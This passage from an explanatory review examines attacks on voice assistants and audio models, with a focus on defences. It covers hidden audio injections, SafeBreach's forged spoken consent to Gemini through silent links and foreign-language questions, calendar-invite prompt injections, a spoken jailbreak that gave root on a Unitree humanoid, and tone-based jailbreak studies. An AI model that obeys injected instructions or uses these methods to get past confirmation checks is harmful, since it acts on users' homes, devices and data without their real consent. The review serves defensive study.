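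These rates somewhat overstate how well the attack works, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on the open model. The commercial targets were also closely related to models that anyone can download. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recordings made for one model family don't yet work well on another. An assistant whose maker has published no related model should therefore be considerably harder to attack.

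The researchers also sent the recordings to the models as data, without playing them through a loudspeaker. They did not test a phone or smart speaker, so it is unknown how well the fine changes survive in a real room. They did not ask anyone to listen to the recordings either. The claim that people would not notice the changes rests on calculated measures of similarity between each altered recording and a version of the original with an added echo. The results show that the changes resemble an echo, but someone who knows the original song might still notice the difference.

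### Defences against altered recordings

Chen and colleagues tried five safeguards:

| Safeguard | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Show the model examples of hidden instructions and tell it to ignore them | Attack success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most types of attack |
| Self-check | Ask the model whether its reply fits the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of clean recordings |
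| Masking | Hide some of the audio tokens and see how much the model's predictions change | Error rates of 21% to 36%, when set to miss attacks as often as it raises false alarms |
| Distortion | Filter or resample the sound and see how much the predictions change | Little better than guessing |
| Attention | Compare the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the request | Caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct |

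The self-check worked best against blatant attacks and almost never caught the ones that made the model refuse a request or say it could not hear. Such replies look like ordinary failures. Distorting the sound failed to stop the attacks, probably because an echo survives filtering better than the faint noise that earlier attacks added.

Attention is the most promising signal because the recording has to attract an unusual share of the model's attention to override the user's request. An attacker who knows about the detector can settle for a smaller share. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector is still useful, but its first result overstates how well it would protect against attackers who know about it.

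False alarms could also be a problem. If the test used equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 recordings, 100 of them malicious, would catch 93 of the malicious ones and also flag about 1,900 harmless ones. Blocking all the harmless ones would annoy many users, but asking for confirmation before a tool call would delay them by only a few seconds.

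### Evidence of use outside the laboratory

There appears to be no well-documented case of a criminal using ultrasound, a laser or an altered recording against someone's voice assistant. TechRadar's *This devious cyberattack can target all your smart speakers without you realizing* noted that researchers, not criminals, had revealed the NUIT attack. Doug Szajda, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, has said that attempts to trick commercial voice systems are still mainly proofs of concept.

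Accounts of the research can make the danger sound more immediate. After IEEE Spectrum reported the work of Chen and colleagues in May 2026, many other outlets repeated the story. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, the signals can hijack smart speakers, but Chen and colleagues had not tested any.

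The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that ultrasonic attacks are rare, though it is not conclusive, because a hidden attack might go unnoticed. The assistant may answer aloud, and the Echo that Zhang and colleagues tested kept a log from which they could play back what it had recorded. Widespread use would probably have left owners puzzled by strange commands in their logs. Criminals also have little reason to use ultrasound, since an ultrasonic attack reaches a few metres at most and an ordinary voice through an open window may work just as well.

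Altered recordings are a more serious threat because one file can reach many people. Chen and colleagues took between about half an hour and two hours to prepare one on two graphics processors, and they have published their code. Ling and colleagues published theirs without the part that generates the hidden signal. The most likely first targets are probably AI agents that fetch audio from websites and messages by themselves. These agents receive the file directly, so the alterations don't have to survive being played aloud in a room, and there may be nobody listening who could notice something wrong.

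## A spoken yes to a question Gemini never read aloud

An attacker who expects a confirmation step, such as Voxtral-Mini's question before it sent an email, can try to forge the answer. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), from the security company SafeBreach, describes how its researcher Or Yair did this to Gemini, Google's assistant on Android phones. A stranger's message arrives as a notification, and the owner asks Gemini what has come in. Gemini's written reply includes a question about opening the windows at home, which the owner does not hear or cannot understand. The reply ends with a harmless question, such as whether that was all. The owner says yes to that, and Gemini opens the windows.

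Yair reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November Google confirmed that it had mitigated the problem, and SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), there is no evidence that anyone used the technique against real victims.

### The calendar invitations of 2025

The attack built on *Invitation Is All You Need!*, in which Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. The attacker needed only an ordinary computer and the victim's email address. When the victim asked Gemini about the week's events, Gemini read the invitation's title along with the others and followed the instructions in it, which makes this a prompt injection.

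Gemini's design limited what such an injection could do. A central language model, the orchestrator, assigns work to specialised agents, including one for the calendar and one for home devices. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, so the calendar agent could not open a window by itself, but it passed its output, including the hidden instructions, to the orchestrator. Google also stopped an injection from starting an unrelated agent immediately. The researchers got around this with delayed tool invocation, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated earlier. The instructions made Gemini wait until the user said something like "thanks" before acting.

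Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reported that the researchers used the method to turn off the lights, start the boiler and roll up the shutters on four windows in a Tel Aviv apartment. On phones, they streamed the victim's video through Zoom, downloaded a file, found the victim's approximate location and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. In one case, a Zoom call began after the user answered "no" when Gemini asked whether it could do anything else.

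The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, but the researchers did not carry out all of them. They relied on Rehberger's earlier demonstration for planting disinformation in Gemini's memory, and said the same technique could be used for phishing and a self-spreading worm. The evidence for the home and Zoom attacks is stronger because the researchers filmed them.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings on 22 February 2025. Google responded by requiring confirmation for more of the risky operations, checking links more strictly and improving the classifiers that look for malicious instructions in incoming text. In an example from Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini shows the three events on the screen and asks the user to confirm. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told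 Wired that some things should not be fully automated and that "users should be in the loop".

Wen also objected that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. They replied that some of the attacks had worked through an email subject or a document title instead. In its statement in the paper, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", but the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

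### How Yair forged the yes

For the new attack, Yair used notifications instead of the calendar. An Android feature called Utilities lets Gemini read and answer notifications, and according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, it works automatically unless the owner disconnects it. Anyone who can make a phone show a notification, through SMS, WhatsApp, Slack or another app, could therefore put text where Gemini can read it.

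That was enough for Yair to make Gemini announce a fake message, supposedly from the victim's manager, asking for documents to be put in a shared folder. The attacker did not need to know the manager's name, because the instructions could make Gemini use the first real sender it found in the notifications.

Making Gemini act was harder. When Yair tried delayed tool invocation again, Gemini refused every time. By trial and error, he found that it would still open the window if the user asked directly, or if Gemini first asked whether to open it and the user said yes. Yair concluded that a security check compares the user's last words with Gemini's last output and allows the action if the words make sense as a reply. He inferred this without seeing Gemini's internals, but it explains both the refusals and the success of what he tried next.

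A check of this kind is sensible, since "thanks" does not answer a question about windows. Its weakness is that it uses the question Gemini wrote, which may differ from the one the owner heard. Yair exploited the difference in two ways:

- **A foreign language.** Gemini asks the real question in a language the owner doesn't know, then a harmless one in English. The owner takes the foreign words for a glitch and answers the English question.
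- **A silent link.** Gemini's voice skips the text of certain links. The real question goes into the link text, where it appears on the screen, while the voice apologises for an error and asks if the owner is still there.

He then put the foreign text inside the silent link. The conversation sounded normal, and an owner who glanced at the screen would see only a link in an unfamiliar language.

A voice assistant makes this easier because it opens the microphone after asking a question and waits for a reply. With typed chat, the attacker has to hope the victim writes something suitable. SafeBreach's videos show that the attacks were possible, but it published no success rate. It also did not measure how many people would say yes after their phone unexpectedly spoke to them in Chinese.

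### What the forged yes could do

With the forged yes, Yair could again control windows, lights and a boiler. He also made a phone join a Zoom meeting and stream video. By then, Google had started checking web addresses against Safe Browsing, its database of dangerous sites, but Gemini would open an address that counted as safe and then follow a redirect to Zoom. For this demonstration, Yair set the test phone to point SafeBreach's own domain to a server he controlled. A real attacker would need a domain with a clean record, which SafeBreach considers easy to get because a site that stays harmless for a while is automatically classified as safe.

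The new technique also made lasting changes, which the researchers had not managed with the calendar invitations. Gemini stored a false name for the user, "Danny", in its long-term memory and set up a daily task to read out recent messages at 8 p.m. The name is harmless, but the memory belongs to the user's account, so a more damaging entry could affect Gemini on the user's other devices too. Google seems to have guarded these lasting changes more strictly than single actions, but the forged yes got past those protections too.

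### What Google changed

According to SafeBreach, Google stopped the attack by improving its content classifier. The change was on Google's servers, so owners did not have to update anything. Owners who want more protection can disconnect Utilities or withdraw the Google app's permission to read notifications, but then Gemini can no longer read their messages to them.

The classifier is supposed to catch the hostile message before Gemini acts on it. In its account, SafeBreach doesn't mention any change to how Gemini matches a yes to a question. If that hasn't changed, a message that gets past the classifier could forge consent again. Attackers can keep rewording a message, in any language Gemini understands, until a version gets through.

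The history gives some reason to doubt that filtering will be enough. In their 2025 paper, Nassi and colleagues scored each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, such as the equipment and expertise it required, with higher scores for easier attacks. Most of the calendar attacks averaged 2.5, which counted as "very likely". With five proposed safeguards in place, the average fell to about 1.2, which counted as "unlikely". The researchers assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. However, Yair reported a way around Google's defences about two months after Google had described them publicly, and he found it by experimenting on Gemini from the outside. Google's defences were not the same five, so his attack does not test the estimate directly.

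### Confirmation while driving

A confirmation step protects people only if they hear and understand exactly what they are approving. This is harder to ensure for drivers, who should not be looking at a screen. Google's *Your drive, upgraded* promotes Gemini in the car as a way to follow group chats "without you ever having to look at a screen". According to the company's *Driving just got more productive — and fun — with Gemini and more*, over 250 million cars support Android Auto, Google's system for using a phone through the car, though not all their drivers use Gemini.

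The silent link suits this situation because a driver who is watching the road doesn't see a question on the screen, but Gemini's check treated the question as if the driver had read it. Even an honest confirmation can fail in this way. In Google's example of the Saturday events, seeing which three events Gemini is about to delete protects the user. In a car, Gemini would have to read out all three or wait until the driver had parked.

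Summaries cause a similar problem. Gemini shortens long messages before reading them aloud, which is useful for a family chat about dinner. If it shortened a request for consent, it might leave out the detail that would have made the driver refuse.

Some of the other safeguards Nassi and colleagues propose also depend on a screen. A countdown with a cancel button, for example, gives a driver little chance to intervene. A spoken notice after every action would at least reach the driver, who could then have the window closed again. Undoing the action is enough for a boiler, but a driver an hour from home can't know whether a burglar climbed in before the window closed.

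The foreign-language variant would still be a problem in a parked car, because the owner could not understand the question on the screen either. Besides reading everything aloud, Gemini therefore has to ask the question in the owner's language, and no other question should come between it and the answer.

### What a sound spoken confirmation needs

Gemini's question was unreliable because a language model wrote it after reading the attacker's message. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) illustrates the same fault with a web page. A user asks an assistant to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the page's "Save draft" button sends 5,000 to a criminal. A confirmation that repeats the button's label looks right, so the user approves it. If the confirmation instead takes its details from the form behind the button, it shows the transfer, the recipient and the amount, and the user refuses.

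Trusted code should therefore write the question, meaning ordinary software that a message can't influence. It should take the details from the tool call that is waiting to run. For a spoken confirmation, this could work as follows:

1. The assistant holds back the tool call and stores it with all its details.
2. Trusted code turns those details into a short question in the owner's language, such as "Open the living-room window?"
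3. The assistant reads the whole question aloud and then opens the microphone, without letting the language model add anything.
4. A yes within the next few seconds releases that one tool call, once. If any detail changes, the assistant has to ask again.

Under these rules, a yes to "Are you there?" does not authorize any action, because the question did not come from the trusted code. If the hostile message did produce a tool call, the owner, who had asked only for messages, would hear a plain question about the window and would probably say no.

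The second step needs care because the details may come from an attacker. In the 2025 attacks, the instructions were in the title of a calendar event, and a question such as "Delete this event?" might include that title. The code should shorten such text and make clear that somebody else wrote it. It could also give the source of the request, such as a message from an unknown number.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) provides some evidence that tying approval to an action's real effect works. It uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with attackers who forge the description of what an agent is about to do. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time under the weakest approval designs and between 3% and 5% under the stronger ones. In banking, the rate fell from 67% to 1% or less. However, the approver was a program that compared the entire request with what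 it should have contained. Drivers who have already said yes to nine harmless questions that day will listen less carefully to the tenth, so an assistant should save its questions for actions that matter.

A further check can compare the action with the user's original request. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a two-sentence note on a web page led a browser agent to press "Approve access" itself, although the user had only asked it to read and summarise a page. A check against the user's task rejected all 70 attacks. With 70 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4%, and an attacker who knew about the check might do better. But the check would suit Gemini's case well. Owners could still open a window by asking directly, while a request to hear new messages gives no reason to open one, whatever the owner says afterwards.

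A question can describe a single action accurately and still miss the danger of several actions combined. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a user who wants an agent to check invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note interfere with the work, and the agent then asks for permission to send a report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the user did want to send a report, so the user can't tell from the question that sending this one would break their rule. The paper proposes that approval requests should describe the combined effect of the agent's actions, measured against the user's original instructions. Such requests would be longer, and a driver may have to wait until the car has stopped to deal with them.

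## The humanoid robot taken over by a spoken sentence

The forged yes let Yair open windows and start video calls, both of which Google had built Gemini to do. In December 2025, researchers at DARKNAVY, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, described how a single spoken sentence made a humanoid robot's voice assistant run commands that it should never have been able to run. The attack gave them full control of the robot's computer.

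The company showed its work at two events. At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai used a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree that costs about 100,000 yuan ($14,200), according to Villpress' *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. According to a Slashdot item with the same title, they hijacked the robot by speaking to it and then took over a second one, and a robot struck a mannequin. On 28 December, Qu, Xu and Xiao explained the weaknesses behind such takeovers in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the 39C3 hacker congress in Hamburg. They had studied several Unitree models, mainly the G1 humanoid, and put its sales at more than 50,000.

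### From a sentence to full control

The G1 carries an agent, a program that turns what people say into actions. heise online's *39C3* reported that it uses ChatGPT's language model to interpret voice commands. In general terms, the attack worked like this:

1. The agent receives a sentence, spoken or typed, and passes it to the language model.
2. The sentence jailbreaks the model, which responds with a command for the robot's operating system instead of a movement or an answer.
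3. The agent hands that command to the operating system.
4. The operating system runs it as root, the administrator account that can do anything on the computer.

Someone with root access can read every file, install software and rewrite the programs that run the robot. Qu and colleagues report gaining live video from the camera and control of the loudspeaker, among other things. A typed sentence works as well as a spoken one, so the attack can't depend on tone of voice or on sounding like the owner.

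The demonstrations show that the attack was possible, but not how reliably it worked. The researchers set up both events themselves, and the published accounts don't report a success rate, the number of failed attempts or any test in a noisy room. Both demonstrations also involved only one maker, Unitree. *BadRobot*, an earlier research paper, found that ordinary spoken conversation could lead other robots built on language models to break their safety rules, so the jailbreak is not unique to Unitree. But *BadRobot* is about harmful movements, and is not evidence that other makers let a voice assistant act as root.

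### Flaws that needed no speech

Press reports, such as OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, often conflate the spoken attack with other flaws that the same researchers exploited. The second robot at GEEKCon was not connected to any network, and the first one took it over within minutes by short-range wireless, without anyone speaking to it.

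The reports don't identify the wireless flaw, but a suitable one was already public. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a weakness in the Bluetooth set-up of four Unitree models. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed it in September 2025. An infected robot could use it to find and infect others in range. Makris and Finisterre were a different team, and their method didn't involve speech.

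The talk in Hamburg covered several more routes into the robot:

| Route | What it gave the researchers | Role of speech |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence to the voice agent | Root access to the robot's computer | Spoken or typed |
| The radio link to the hand-held remote control | Control of another person's G1, without its pairing password | None |
| Unitree's cloud management service | A way to reach any G1 connected to the internet | None |
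| Altered firmware, the robot's built-in software | Movements that Unitree had locked on the cheaper G1 Air, and powerful punches | A codeword set off the punches, but only after the alteration |

In the recorded demonstration in the last row, a robot boxed a test dummy when a codeword triggered behavior that researchers had already installed. According to heise online, they had first spent two weeks taking apart the program that protects the firmware, and then changed it. This row is the easiest to misread because the robot looks like a voice assistant obeying a violent order.

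Another robot takeover may not have involved speech. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes watching Qu take over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The light on its head turned from blue to red, it stopped responding to its controller, and it rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. Xiao told Qiao that in such an attack, the hacker first gains remote control and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Qiao doesn't mention a spoken command at either stage.

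The cloud flaw makes the spoken attack more serious. Qu and colleagues said the flaw and the attack together formed a complete path to controlling any Unitree robot on the internet. Since the agent also accepts text, an attacker who got in through the cloud would presumably not need to be within earshot.

### Unitree's response

Unitree told the researchers that it could fix the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware, so existing robots remain exposed to anyone nearby with the right radio equipment. The robot's software should be far easier to change than a radio chip, but Unitree does not appear to have said publicly whether it has restricted what the voice agent can do. No one appears to have independently retested the spoken attack.

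The company has since become quicker at dealing with other flaws. Qiao reported that it set up a security department in the second half of 2025, when some of its Chinese competitors still had none. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a new way to get root access over Bluetooth to the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) noted at the time that nobody had verified which firmware versions were safe. By early December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree had corrected its cloud service in July, released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, and paid Laflamme $6,700. Laflamme had not checked the new firmware himself.

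Slow repairs are common in robotics. Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes a new public database in which 127 of 255 robot flaws, about half, had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have unconfirmed fixes.

### Why the agent's privileges decided the harm

The wording of the sentence affected only whether the model produced a forbidden command. The command's effect then depended on the agent's privileges, meaning the operations the operating system allowed it to carry out. If the agent had only been able to move the robot's arms and legs, the same sentence would have produced a line of useless text.

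A maker could leave the privileges unchanged and train the model to refuse more firmly. This helps, but it is a weak defence on its own because refusals vary with how somebody asks. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the conversation module of Unitree's Go2 robot dog applied safety rules unevenly across languages. Even if a better model resisted 99% of attempts, a stranger talking to a robot in a hotel lobby could keep trying, and a single success would give them permanent root access.

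Speaker recognition doesn't solve the problem either. It might keep the stranger out, but the owner could be tricked into reading out or playing the sentence, and has no reason to run root commands by voice anyway. In the formula from the first section, the fault is that *u* can stand for operations that nobody should be able to run by voice.

Robots may end up with excessive privileges because these make developers' work easier. The robotics engineer Lin Yipei told Qiao that Unitree's four-legged robots, which went mostly to researchers, schools and consumers, often shipped with remote login and low-level control switched on for debugging. Makers of mass-produced products such as cars usually turn these functions off. An agent that runs as root fits the same pattern, though Lin was not talking about the voice agent.

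### A fixed list of permitted actions

The alternative is to give the model a fixed list of actions and no access to the operating system. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes a voice-controlled G1 EDU with a similar design. Its language model can make the robot walk forwards or backwards, turn, stop, move its hands, grasp, release and gesture. It can also read the battery level and the distance to the nearest person. Each movement command includes a speed, as a percentage of the maximum.

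In such a design, the model makes a tool call by choosing an action and filling in its details. For example, it might call "walk forward" at 20% speed when somebody asks the robot to come closer. Ordinary software should then check that the action is on the list and the details are within range, and discard anything else. If somebody jailbreaks the model into writing an operating-system command, the software discards it because it isn't on the list.

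With this design, DARKNAVY's sentence might still have fooled the model. The speaker could have made the robot walk, wave or grab something, which can be dangerous near people. But the speaker could not have installed software that survived a restart, altered the firmware or used the robot's computer to attack a second robot. The video would have stayed private unless the list included an action for sending it. The radio and cloud flaws would have remained, since they bypass the agent.

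The list of allowed actions has to be narrow to work. An action such as "run a program", or one that passes free text to the operating system, would let the attacker regain control. The agent should also run under an account with few rights, so that a mistake in the software that checks the list doesn't give the attacker the whole computer. For the same reason, a call-centre agent should be able to open only a limited part of the customer database.

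### Harm from actions on the list

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), an analysis of threats to robots that use language models, distinguishes attacks that make a robot go beyond its allowed actions from attacks that misuse those actions. A fixed list of allowed actions addresses the first kind, which is the kind DARKNAVY carried out. How far an attacker can misuse the allowed actions depends on which ones the maker put on the list.

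Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports a test at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. A team called BT6 connected a Go2 to Google's Gemini Robotics models and influenced it only through its camera and microphone, without hacking its controller or changing its firmware. Phrases spoken nearby could make the robot behave more aggressively, and a printed code got it to run at a person and jump. BT6 also found a built-in skill for attacking people in the Go2's firmware, and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. A list that included either would give little protection. Antipov gives no success rates. BT6 had chosen the models itself, so the test doesn't show how Unitree's own voice assistant would respond.

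A very short list of actions can keep even a successful attack fairly harmless. At the CyberSec 2026 conference in Taiwan, researchers from the security company VicOne demonstrated a robot dog that they had trained to make two gestures, a heart when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and a raised fist when it saw a boxer. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes how placing a flyer with words about combat over the woman's picture made the dog raise its fist instead. The attack, which used print rather than speech, succeeded, but the dog could do nothing worse than make the wrong gesture.

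Useful robots need longer lists of actions, many of which are safe only in some circumstances. For example, a robot can safely walk at full speed in an empty hall but not beside a child. Bajrami and colleagues tested whether language models follow such limits when given them in writing. One rule capped the speed at 30% when a person was less than a metre away, and another required a stop at less than half a metre. Each test session had 100 commands, including attempts to make the model ignore the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never. GPT-4o-mini broke them 3.8 times per session on average, and 7.2 times when the researchers shortened the conversation history it received.

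These results come from typed commands and invented sensor readings, and newer models have overtaken the three small ones tested. Still, a speed limit near people is too important to depend on the choice of model. Bajrami and colleagues recommend that ordinary software enforce such limits, leaving the language model to judge matters that are hard to reduce to a number, such as not handing somebody a tool blade-first. That software would slow the robot down however urgently somebody told it to hurry. It could also avoid some false refusals, since only Gemini consistently slowed to the permitted speed, while the other models sometimes refused to move.

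The stop command needs similar treatment. BT6 describes failures in which a robot ignored, delayed or reinterpreted its operator's commands because of something it had heard or seen earlier. A stop button should therefore cut off movement without going through the language model.

Makers will want longer lists of permitted movements for commercial reasons. Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said in August 2026 that the breakthrough for robots would come when they could enter an unfamiliar home and do about 80% of tasks from spoken or written commands alone (Fortune, 2026). A model can do many of these tasks by combining simple actions, such as walking, grasping and releasing, in new orders. Some researchers instead let the model write its own programs to control the robot. Those programs would need the same restrictions, so that they could call the listed movements but not access the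 operating system.

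## Panic, anger and command in the speaker's tone

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, kept the words of each request the same and changed only the delivery, whereas DARKNAVY's attack on the robot did not depend on tone of voice. Alibaba's open audio language model, Qwen2-Audio, complied with 4 of 95 harmful requests in a neutral voice and 38 of the same 95 in a panicked one.

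Such an attack would need no technical skill, and the transcript would look the same whatever the tone. But other researchers tested frightened and angry speech on the same model and found almost no effect, so it is unclear how much an attacker can gain from tone alone.

### Six deliveries of the same request

Qian and Li call their method PJ-Break. They took 100 requests that a model should refuse from two public collections, covering violence, illegal activities, hate speech, self-harm, misinformation and invasions of privacy. A commercial speech synthesiser read each request aloud in six ways: neutral, panicked, angry, commanding, fast and whispered. The researchers set every recording to the same loudness, so an angry voice could not succeed just by being louder. They discarded five requests, three because a transcription of the speech did not match the text closely enough, one for poor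 sound and one because it duplicated another, leaving 95.

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and a program that looks for keywords each rated every reply. An attack counted as a success if at least two of the three classified the reply as harmful and the reply contained a few sentences of substance. On a sample of 200 replies, these automatic ratings matched those of a panel of three people about as well as the panel members' ratings matched one another.

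Each delivery got one try per request on Qwen2-Audio:

| Delivery | Successes out of 95 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 4.2% |
| Panicked | 38 | 40.0% |
| Angry | 35 | 36.8% |
| Fast | 32 | 33.7% |
| Commanding | 29 | 30.5% |
| Whispered | 28 | 29.5% |
| At least one of the six | 44 | 46.3% |

The commanding recordings used a different, male voice because the usual voice could not go low enough. The other five deliveries still succeeded on 40 requests, so the change of speaker doesn't explain the result.

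The six deliveries mostly worked on the same requests, so trying all of them added little to using panic alone. If they had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 88% of the requests. Panic failed on 57 requests, and the other five deliveries together succeeded on only 6 of those, leaving 51 that failed in every tone. An attacker whose panicked request is refused therefore has little to gain from repeating it in an angry voice.

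Newer and larger models were more resistant. GPT-4o complied with 15 of the 95 requests (15.8%) in at least one of the six deliveries, compared with about 2% in a neutral voice. The figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 21.2%, compared with at most 3.4% for typed or neutral requests.

These two comparisons are less reliable than the one for panic on Qwen2-Audio, because the neutral voice had one try and PJ-Break had six. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some requests succeed through repetition alone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request, and a language-model judge found at least one success for half of them. Playing the neutral recording six times would have been a fairer control.

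### Tone compared with wording

Qian and Li also tested whether emotional words have the same effect as an emotional voice. They added urgency, anger or claims of authority to the text and had the synthesiser read it flatly. This succeeded on 11 of the 95 requests, while the original wording in emotional voices succeeded on 44. Using both succeeded on 48, which is too small an increase to rule out chance.

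The 44 is the total for all six deliveries, and the paper does not state how many tries the emotional wording had. If it had only one, the fair comparison is with panic alone, 38 against 11. Tone was much more effective than wording either way, but Qian and Li tried only brief additions to the wording, and other kinds of verbal pressure may be stronger.

An earlier method, *StyleBreak* (2025), rewrites the request to add emotion and then picks a speaking style to suit it. Qian and Li built their own version and gave it six tries, and it succeeded on 27 requests. They also tested a brute-force method, which made up to 7,000 random changes to a recording and succeeded 41% of the time. Six deliveries chosen in advance thus did at least as well as a search a thousand times larger.

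The attacks also worked with human voices. Three people each recorded 20 of the requests in a coached panic and again in a commanding tone, which gave 60 recordings of each. The panicked requests succeeded 25 times (42%) and the commanding ones 19 times (32%), close to the rates for synthetic voices. But the paper reports no calm recordings by the same people, so it is unclear how many of those requests would have succeeded without the panic or command. In the test closest to what a smart speaker would pick up, the researchers played synthetic recordings from a smartphone one metre away. They report that the attacks succeeded less often but give no count.

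### Persuasive voices and the story around a request

Psychologists have found that a confident or warm voice can make people more willing to go along with a message. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this research to design five speaking styles: authoritative, warm, urgent, calmly emotional and playful. Most of their tests put each request inside a story using DeepInception, an existing jailbreak for typed text in which fictional characters work on the forbidden task in scenes nested within scenes.

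The table gives the average attack success rates over three collections of harmful requests:

| Model | Neutral voice | Weakest to strongest of the five styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 48.1% | 53.6% to 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.3% | 84.8% to 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.5% | 74.4% to 76.6% |

The story in the request accounted for most of the compliance. Gemini complied 87% of the time when the voice was neutral, and slightly less often with three of the five speaking styles. On GPT-4o Realtime, every style raised compliance, by 6 to 9 percentage points on average.

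Qwen2.5-Omni seems to show the largest gain, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, the paper gives two neutral-voice figures for this model on the same collection, 56% and 80%. The best style reached 85%, so the gain could be 28 points or 4. Second, the model refused in only 13% of the failed spoken attempts. In the rest, it stopped partway through its answer or repeated the same sentences endlessly, so a different speaking style may simply have helped it finish its reply.

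Yu and colleagues report a 98% success rate in their abstract. They reached it on Gemini by combining speaking styles with another attack that rewrites the request over 30 rounds. That attack succeeded 90% of the time with an ordinary voice, so the styles added about 9 percentage points.

Without the story, tone made almost no difference. An urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. If the test used all 300 requests in the collection, that is about two more successes on GPT-4o Realtime and four more on Gemini. Yu and colleagues conclude in an appendix that tone alone is not enough, because GPT-4o complied with 5% of bare requests as text, 6% in plain speech and 6% in an authoritative voice. That conclusion fits their results better than their claim that the increase with an urgent voice is evidence that delivery alone can work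 as an attack.

Their test with human speakers again used stories, but with only 20 requests. With GPT-4o, an authoritative delivery succeeded on 11 requests and plain speech on 9. With Gemini, the figures were 14 and 12. Differences of two requests could easily be due to chance.

### Why the results disagree

A third study, *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), sharpens the disagreement. The researchers took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, one of the two collections that Qian and Li used, and synthesised them in a neutral voice and in five emotions, each at three strengths. They remade any recording for which fewer than three listeners agreed on the emotion and its strength.

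The studies overlap on several models, so it is possible to compare their results for requests without a story:

| Model | Study | Neutral voice | Emotional voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Qian and Li | 4.2% | 40.0% (panic) |
| Qwen2-Audio | Feng and colleagues | 1.5% | 1.5% (fear), 1.2% (anger) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qian and Li | at most 3.4% | 21.2% (any of six deliveries) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Feng and colleagues | 3.1% | 2.9% (fear), 2.8% (anger) |
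| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yu and colleagues | 4.3% | 5.6% (urgent) |

All three studies found that the models refuse nearly all requests made in a neutral voice. Their results differ only for emotional voices. The extra tries could explain part of the gap for Gemini, but not for Qwen2-Audio, where requests in a panicked voice succeeded 40% of the time on a single try.

How the voices sounded may be part of the explanation. Qian and Li describe their panicked delivery as close to a scream, while Feng and colleagues imitated acted emotions, some of them mild. But stronger emotion did not reliably produce more harmful replies in Feng and colleagues' tests. When they compared different strengths of each model's most dangerous emotion, the middle strength produced the most harmful replies on five of the ten models. On MiniCPM-o, however, 16.9% of replies were harmful with strong anger, compared with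 3.5% with mild anger. A forceful voice can therefore make some models give more harmful replies, but which emotion works varies by model, and on SALMONN 7B the neutral voice was the most dangerous.

Feng and colleagues also sent each recording with a typed instruction to respond to the speech, which could have changed how the models treated it. The studies also judged responses differently, which can affect the results. Nguyen and colleagues found that requests in less common languages succeeded 96% of the time according to a keyword check but only 2.7% according to a language-model judge. However, a lenient judge would have raised Qian and Li's figure for the neutral voice too. Judging could explain the gap only if the judges mistook something specific to the emotional conversations for compliance, such as long and anxious attempts to help. Their agreement with human readers makes that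 unlikely.

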